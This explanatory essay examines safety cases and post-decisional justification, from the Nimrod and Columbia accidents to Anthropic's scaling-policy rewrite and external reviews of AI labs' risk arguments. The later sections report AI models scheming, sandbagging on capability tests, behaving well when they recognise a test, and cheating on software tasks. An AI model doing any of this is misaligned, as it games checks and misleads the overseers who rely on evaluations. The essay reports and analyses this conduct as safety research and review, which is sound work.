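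Nuclear operators had used safety cases since a 1965 law. Offshore oil followed after fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases, and regulations in 1992 required them. In a passage in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, Cullen called a safety case the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". The regulator would ask questions, but the safety case was meant first for the company itself.

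### The loss of a Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried very hot air. Engineers had created the danger in three stages by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

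Regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002, 33 years after the Nimrod XV230 entered service. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

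The executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what BAE, the ministry's team and QinetiQ each did wrong. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. BAE apologised "unreservedly" for its failings the day after the review came out, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

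Many of the errors were simple. The safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in the area around the duct, but no such system existed. It also described the duct as being used only when the engines started, although crews used it routinely in flight. The writers put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, which the Military Aviation Authority calls far too optimistic, since the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. Crews and mechanics at the Nimrod's base could have corrected these errors. But nobody had involved them, and very few knew the safety case existed, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

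The review's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew. An AI lab could reason the same way from only a few successful releases.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them instead of the manufacturer, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted them to be short, accessible and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry rejected the new name, and the ministry's manual still uses the old one.

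AI labs already write their own safety arguments, which satisfies part of Haddon-Cave's advice. But he wanted aircrews involved because they knew the aircraft best and could die if it was unsafe. A lab's staff also know their models well, but they may own shares in the company and want the launch to go ahead.

### An argument for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. The first of her objections listed in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) is that making such an argument invites confirmation bias, or looking for evidence that supports a conclusion one already has.

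An engineer who has never expressed a view on an aircraft, and doesn't care whether it flies, may still collect mostly favourable evidence if the assignment is to "show that it is safe". This differs from defensive bolstering, which people do to protect a position they have taken in front of others. Telling the engineer early about a review would not change the assignment. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias.

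Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York who helped develop the methods for writing safety cases, worried more about timing. His 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, as summarised by the Military Aviation Authority, describes seven traps. In the first, engineers start the safety case after they have finished the design. If they then find a serious problem, they must redesign the system, restrict its use, or write what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", which admits that something doesn't quite work as intended but explains why that is acceptable. Redesign is often too expensive or politically awkward, so they write the apologetic safety case instead.

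Kelly's complaint is as much about cost as psychology. Even an unbiased engineer would find it harder to get a wing redesigned after the factory had built fifty of them.

Some defenders of safety cases think critics exaggerate how often engineers write them only at the end of a project. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections that assume this always happens, though they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible. Practice seems mixed. Slides from a 2019 IRSE railway signalling conference describe a safety manager who gathered evidence throughout a project and still found the work concentrated in the last weeks or even days.

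Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have the same weakness. They argue that most of the published outlines would justify a release because tests of the finished model found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers test too, but they rely mainly on design decisions that make a crash unlikely. The comparison is a little unfair to AI labs, which can't yet predict a model's abilities from its design. But a lab can still choose what to leave out of the training data, and it can't easily change that choice a week before launch.

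### Tests that change nobody's mind

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) studied safety work that makes people more confident than its findings justify. They called this "probative blindness" and looked for it in the records of four disasters.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Before leaving the well, the crew had to check that a cement barrier was holding back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it rose again, which would mean a leak. It rose in all three tests. The crew decided that something must be squeezing the pipe and causing a false reading. They repeated the test using a different pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and counted that as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

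In another case, several companies relied on one weak test. The maker of the Boeing 787's batteries drove a nail through a single cell in 2006 and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. The company that designed the power unit used this result, and Boeing used that company's analysis in its own, which the American aviation regulator reviewed. The final estimate was that a battery cell would give off smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Cells gave off smoke on two aircraft within the first 52,000 flight hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one such failure in that time would have been about 1 in 190,000.

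Rae and Alexander suggest that this is more likely when people strongly expect the system to be safe, care more about completing the required steps than about what they find, or regard an analysis as successful only if it reveals no problems. A faulty test is always a possible explanation for an unwelcome result, and it is a tempting one when everyone believes the system is safe.

Rae and Alexander developed these ideas in hindsight, from cases that had ended badly. They did not compare these cases with projects that went well, and they present the causes they propose as cautious hypotheses. Their definition also requires that the work left people's beliefs unchanged, but a good test of a safe system may also leave beliefs unchanged. It is more useful to ask how likely the same result would have been if the system were dangerous. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 4% chance that a model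 is dangerous, and a test passes 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. A pass should lower the assessor's estimate only to 3.8%, so it can't justify writing "below 1%".

### Putting a number on the argument

Researchers have proposed formulas for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case's conclusion. An analyst rates each piece of evidence, and software combines the ratings. Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, examined 12 of these methods and found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy answers. The researchers who proposed the methods had tried one on 31 master's students and asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of another. For most of the methods, they had only worked through an example in which the answer looked reasonable.

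Graydon and Holloway then made small changes to the examples and found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods. They could not reproduce a suitable example for the other three. In one test, they used an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 separate hazards. The method scored how well the evidence supported the conclusion, from 0 to 1:

| Version of the argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
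| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 |
| Same evidence, but with 19 of the well-supported hazards counted as one | 0.079 |

One method's score hardly changed when the evidence for one hazard collapsed, even though that hazard alone might destroy the aircraft. The score then fell by 90% when the analyst grouped the other hazards differently. With another method, confidence that a system was safe fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.1%.

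Averaging can hide weak evidence behind strong evidence. Suppose a model is safe only if 21 claims are all true, and a lab is 90% sure of 20 of them but only 5% sure of the last. The average is 86%, but the lab can't be more than 5% sure that the model is safe.

Both ways of grouping the hazards are reasonable, so an assessor who has to defend a figure could exploit the choice by picking the grouping that gives 0.765 and showing every step of the calculation. Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may also trust a number more than an equally uncertain judgement in words.

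Their examples don't prove that the methods usually fail, and better ones may exist. In SRI International's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, the doubt about a conclusion is normally the sum of the doubts about the evidence, so averaging can't hide one very doubtful item. This rule is demanding, because with 21 items the average doubt about each would have to be below 0.5% to keep the total under 10%. SRI uses the totals to find the weak parts of an argument, not to make the overall decision.

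### What the defenders can show

The best argument for safety cases is that they make people write down reasoning that a checklist would leave out. A ticked box marked "fire risk assessed" doesn't explain why the risk is acceptable. The Nimrod safety case had to include a reason, and it cited a suppression system that wasn't there, a claim any mechanic who read it could have refuted.

Aviation gives another reason to look beyond checklists. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that it met its safety requirements. Investigators have instead traced failures to requirements that didn't cover every danger. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor. A checklist can confirm that a product meets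 its requirements, but somebody also has to argue that the requirements are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby are not neutral, since they helped invent structured safety cases and now promote a stricter version called Assurance 2.0.

It is much harder to show that safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data don't support her claim. But his figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules, so they can't show what the rules changed. Wilkinson also worked for the British offshore regulator while it was developing the safety case system.

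His best evidence is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. But the review was about perceived benefits, and people who have spent months on a document may be inclined to think it worthwhile.

Major accidents are rare, so it is hard to tell whether safety cases prevent them. An industry that averages one major disaster every ten years has about a 14% chance of going 20 years without one by luck alone. Even 20 years without a disaster after a new rule would be weak evidence that the rule worked. Records of minor injuries don't help much either. Wilkinson points out that they don't correlate with the risk of a major disaster. Habli and colleagues add that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities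 work, so the lack of proof is not unique to safety cases.

### Which failures came from justification?

The Nimrod's dangerous design was an engineering failure, and all three of its stages came before anyone had to write a safety case. The false statements about the duct and the fire system were also poor engineering, and a visit to the aircraft could have prevented them.

Pressure to save money and meet deadlines made things worse. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and the review found that this distracted people from safety. BAE rushed its part of the work. It may have hidden the open hazards from its customer to protect its reputation or to get the job approved, and a better-designed argument would not have removed either motive. The replacement aircraft was also years late, and without that delay XV230 would probably have been retired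 before 2006.

The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is closest to post-decisional justification. The air force had relied on the aircraft for decades before it had to explain why that was safe, and the people who wrote the explanation looked for documents to support that conclusion. But the ministry could still have grounded the fleet or changed the duct, so the safety case was also a chance to make a new decision. The review concluded that competent, careful work would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. Late justification made such work less likely, but not impossible.

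The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a clearer example. A piece of insulating foam hit the wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. Rae and Alexander quote the accident investigators' finding that, before any analysis had started, managers officially shared their belief that the strike was harmless. The managers then required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, rather than the usual requirement to prove that it was safe. The engineers' software predicted dangerous damage, but they believed it overestimated the damage, which they judged acceptable. They knew what their managers thought, so agreement with a known audience may have mattered as much as the earlier commitment.

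Before the previous flight, NASA had also produced a report that put the chance that no foam would come off that part of the fuel tank at 99%. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of a loss as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing foam there, ten times the 1% implied by the report. This was a basic statistical error that anyone could have found by asking how many of the flights had usable photographs.

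Many of these failures happened because reviewers didn't ask the questions they were supposed to ask. QinetiQ's staff could have found the Nimrod's open hazards by reading the reports they approved. Haddon-Cave notes that Lord Cullen had heard a similar complaint years earlier, at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, that auditors checked whether companies were following their safety cases but seldom asked whether the safety cases were any good. BAE's engineers had to produce a justification but had little reason to fear that anyone would test it.

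## How did Anthropic's own rules affect its risk assessments?

Anthropic's risk assessors had a lot at stake in their conclusions because, until February 2026, company policy implied that Anthropic would stop training and releasing models if they became too dangerous for its safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of that policy, says this rule put heavy pressure on the risk assessments. He also says that having to explain the safeguards in writing was useful. His account is unusually direct evidence of how having to justify decisions affects an AI lab, but he is only one witness, and he wanted the rules changed.

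### How the old policy worked

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, included filters against misuse and stronger security against theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about the models that would need those safeguards.

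The central promise of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would therefore have to pause.

Anthropic's rules had an escape clause in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI, describes how the clause expanded. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would also have to press the US government to act.

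The early rules also affected the quality of Anthropic's tests. They required a full round of testing every three months, which Anthropic found made teams test often rather than well. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said the extra time had improved the results. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Omitting them can make a model look safer than it is. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed list of tests with a requirement that staff argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Staff could then use better tests, but the assessments also depended more on how well they argued.

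### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. According to Karnofsky, it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low, though it had not shown that the risk was high. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other work, he wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

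Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials didn't resolve the ambiguity, partly because more capable models had come out by the time each trial ended.

In this case, having to defend its conclusion made Anthropic more cautious. When the company couldn't justify the claim that risk was low, it added protection. This was also practical, since it considered the burden of ASL-3 reasonable.

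In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a foreign state had compromised, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to begin with a jailbreak than with a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to cover such people, and that covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available. These may be good reasons, but NASA's officials also had reasons for relaxing the limits on the shuttle's turbine blades, and a company that rewrites a standard in the month it has to meet it will look as if it is doing the same.

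### What writing it down achieved

When Anthropic activated the new safeguards, it wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed they met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who helped write the report, says that having to gather information from many parts of the company gave the writers a much better idea of where the biggest weaknesses were and which parts of the argument mattered most. Anthropic also found the report useful internally and used it as a model for its later risk reports.

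The report continued to affect decisions after it came out. Staff often had to decide whether to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters worked. Karnofsky recalls colleagues pointing out that they would have to explain any such change in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, without ruling them out.

This is pre-decisional accountability, and its benefit fits Tetlock and Boettger's finding that accountable people are more reluctant to impose new risks. Here the safeguards were already in place, so reluctance to change them made the models safer. The same reluctance could also preserve a filter that blocks useful research without protecting anyone.

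### The pressure at higher thresholds

Karnofsky was more worried about two higher thresholds. A model would reach one, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would reach the other, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic had not spelled out the safeguards for either threshold, but people generally understood that the safeguards would have to stop government-backed thieves.

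Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these lines within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting Anthropic's models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

He wrote that declaring a model over either line could have been "extremely damaging to the company" and would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

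A penalty like this can change what a lab announces even if nobody changes their estimate. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is 40% likely to have crossed a threshold. If crossing it means adding better filters, a cautious lab will announce that the model has crossed it. If crossing it means stopping work for two years, the lab may want to be 90% sure first, and would then announce that the same model has not crossed it.

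In Karnofsky's account, the penalty for reaching a conclusion distorted the assessments, but having to explain the conclusion helped. He also wanted a particular outcome, because he thought that if Anthropic alone paused, less careful companies would take the lead. An assessor who shares that view has an ethical as well as a commercial reason to hope that a model falls short of the threshold.

The contrast isn't perfect, because the safeguards report also carried a penalty. Anthropic's policy barred it from deploying the models in question unless it met the ASL-3 standard, yet Karnofsky still found the report helpful. He thinks this is because ASL-3 was achievable. Engineers could improve a weak filter once they discovered it, but nobody could make Anthropic safe from a foreign intelligence service in a few months. If a model came close to one of the higher thresholds, the company could only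 pause, change the rule or decide that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

Anthropic was more willing to explain a risk than to declare a threshold crossed. A third threshold, AI R&D-4, applied to models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to write a detailed case about the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold from its policy. One would expect this if declaring the threshold crossed was more burdensome than writing the report, but Anthropic may simply have been right about the model.

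### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the higher thresholds, it recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. The consequences of crossing a threshold are now much milder:

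| What a model can do | Safeguards under the old policy | Anthropic's current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known weapons | ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 or better |
| Replace or assist experts who develop new weapons | ASL-4 or above, mostly undefined but expected to stop state-backed thieves | Apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise governments on the likeliest threats |
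| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | ASL-4 or above, as for new weapons | Research better security, log and monitor AI development, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed risk reports |

Anthropic also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. That is some evidence that a public goal can work without the threat of a penalty. But Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident from the start that it could succeed, and judged the result itself.

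Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. Both promises depend on Anthropic's view of its competitors, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply.

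Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. It also redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice. Version 3.1 clarifies that AI must double the pace of progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 adds that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have halved, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without them.

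Both changes ruled out readings under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the point where AI starts to improve itself dramatically, and that this point has been hard to define. That is believable, because steady progress is different from a runaway process. But it is hard to tell an honest clarification from a convenient one when the same company writes and applies the definition.

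### Did Anthropic remove the commitment along with the penalty?

Critics see the pressure that Karnofsky described as a sign that the old rule was working, because a promise to stop is supposed to be hard to keep when the time comes. A rule that requires no sacrifice may lead to more candid reports, but nobody has to act on them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. He had understood the policy as an explicit promise. In his view, a company that can rewrite a commitment at any time hasn't made one, and a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the policy, and that dropping its if-then structure broke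 a meaningful promise.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it would pause alone, and he takes significant responsibility for the change. But he says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also denies that Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, because he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

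Karnofsky's main reply is that no frontier company would have paused for long on its own because of such a policy. A company that cared little about safety would have abandoned the promise as soon as it became burdensome, while one that cared would have let it distort its planning and risk assessments. If he is right, the old rule distorted assessments for the sake of a pause that would never have happened. Critics can answer that even an unreliable promise makes it embarrassing to go ahead without pausing, and Karnofsky himself relies on embarrassment to make the Roadmap work.

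Williams and Freund started out fairly negative about version 3.0 and became more positive. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible alarm, and they doubt a risk report would cause the same reaction, even if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in it. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework". But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that makes promises it won't keep.

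They also considered what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the escape clause. To go ahead, Anthropic would have had to compare its models with its competitors', which would have given it an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

That argument can be misleading even when it is true. Suppose five labs have models that would be equally useful to the same attacker, who has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with any one of them. If one lab withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each lab can truthfully say that it adds nothing to the risk. Yet the risk is still 5%, and it would disappear if all five labs withdrew their models.

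Version 3.0 did not remove this incentive. Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that other models pose the same danger. It must then acknowledge that the risk across the industry is high, describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and report what it has done to encourage regulation. In some cases, the board and the Trust must also approve. These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but Anthropic's own staff still estimate how much risk the company adds.

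Anthropic could instead have kept the penalty and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Gujarat's reform did this with polluting factories, which still faced penalties but no longer chose their auditors. Karnofsky objects that external review of risk reports was still experimental in February 2026, and that suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest were hard to find. An independent reviewer also can't settle a question that the evidence leaves open. In November, METR could say only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold for automated research.

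### How far to trust the account

Karnofsky was in a good position to see the pressure. He had advised Anthropic on the policy since about a year after its adoption, and joined full time in January 2025 to work mainly on it. He had also helped to develop the idea of such policies, so he was criticising his own earlier work. His claim that Anthropic's risk assessments were under distorting pressure also reflects badly on the company, where he was a senior employee.

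But the claim also supports the change he wanted, and he made the claim on the day the change took effect. He had been asking for a new policy since his second month as a full-time employee. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his family had a large financial interest in the company, which no longer had to consider a long pause.

His report of the pressure is stronger evidence than his assurance that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls. People can notice pressure directly, but they often shift towards a convenient view without realising it, and a close judgement rarely looks unreasonable to those who made it. He gives no example of an estimate that changed. Researchers could compare German banks' estimates that affected capital with ones that didn't, but nobody has a second set of Anthropic ratings made by the same staff at the same time when no pause depended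 on the result.

Anthropic's decisions since February allow a rough before-and-after comparison, and the results are mixed. If fear of a pause had been holding ratings down, Anthropic would probably have declared more thresholds crossed once that fear was gone. But in September it still judged that its model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for new biological weapons, although crossing it would now have meant little more than wider filters. This fits Karnofsky's view that the earlier calls were honest, though Anthropic still had some reason not to declare the threshold crossed, because wider filters block more harmless work and annoy customers.

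*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as acceleration that has already happened.

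Version 3.0's measure of acceleration came from the old AI R&D-5 threshold, one of the two that Karnofsky said would have been so damaging to declare crossed. Anthropic declared a version of that threshold crossed nine months after removing most of the penalty for doing so, as his account would predict. But Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal, METR had published its review five days earlier, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things. Zinner also points out that outsiders can't check the determination, because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

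Anthropic then slowed down without a rule that required it to. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff would move to other work, including alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

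A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's filing that it would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The delay is evidence against the first conclusion but is weaker evidence about the second, because Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Six weeks is also far shorter than the pause of possibly several years that Karnofsky feared.

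In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That promise has no threshold, so it gives assessors no reason to keep a rating low. It also depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Habryka made the same complaint about the old policy.

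## Do labs' published safety figures support their conclusions?

Outsiders can check whether a lab's published argument supports its conclusion, though they can't see what its assessors privately believe. Reviewers have found gaps in arguments published by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions. They could seldom tell whether a gap came from a wish to look defensible or from haste, inexperience or the difficulty of the question.

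### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. It would also need situational awareness, an understanding of its own position, such as whether someone is testing it. Lacking either ability would be enough to make the model safe in this respect, and Gemini did poorly on tests of both.

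The argument is stronger because only one of its two judgements needs to be right. If DeepMind was 80% sure that Gemini lacked the first ability and 80% sure that it lacked the second, it could be 96% sure that Gemini lacked at least one, provided the two judgements were independent. But they may not be, because a model could deliberately do badly on both sets of tests, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind's confidence should then be closer to 80%.

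*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six outsiders each spent about one day a week on this argument for three months. The reviewers, who included Bloomfield, used his and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. They praised DeepMind for making a clear claim that didn't require the harder proof that the model had good intentions, and for designing thoughtful tests and releasing them publicly. They also found DeepMind unusually open about possible defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a step in a safety case.

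The first difficulty for Barrett and colleagues was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify. Barrett and colleagues answered that society has not decided, so DeepMind must say what scale of harm it means. For their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

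They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome.

The reviewers' most interesting objection is to the premise that people under a company's normal oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They offered two counter-examples in which severe harm occurred without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that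 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, while CrowdStrike's met it. Both were accidents, but if a company's checks can miss a mistake that large, a model could cause the same damage deliberately and make it look like a mistake. DeepMind could still reply that a software outage, however expensive, doesn't "significantly harm humanity", and because that phrase isn't defined, both sides can be right.

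Barrett and colleagues judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. They also asked how long the safety argument would hold. Situational awareness makes a product more useful, so DeepMind will be trying to increase it, even though the argument depends on the model lacking it.

The review shows a gap between DeepMind's evidence and its claim, at least by the standard for a deployment decision, which the reviewers applied. They deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases. If DeepMind meant the document as research, the document didn't need some of what the reviewers found missing. The reviewers also say that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

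The review also does not show that DeepMind picked this argument because it was easy to defend. The published list of defeaters (doubts about the argument) suggests some preemptive self-criticism, but DeepMind did not estimate how much risk those doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the review's main text does not mention a reply.

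Most of the reviewers' recommendations address information they had to guess. A lab should name the decision that its safety case supports, define the harm, describe the system and where it will run, and say what would make the argument no longer valid. It should publish as much as it can and show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers. Reviewers should form their own view of the main dangers before reading the lab's, so that they don't just adopt its assumptions, and should ask the lab which parts of its argument it considers weakest. The single round of review took about four months of one person's full-time work, so a lab that releases a model every two months would have to start reviews early or hire more reviewers.

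### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had far more contact with the lab it reviews. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic wrote as practice for possible future obligations. In its next two reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's argument.

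The first of the two, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals during testing. METR was uncertain about this because models can probably recognise many such tests as artificial and so behave well. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs of METR's own software tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not tested the two in quite the same way. METR said it was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

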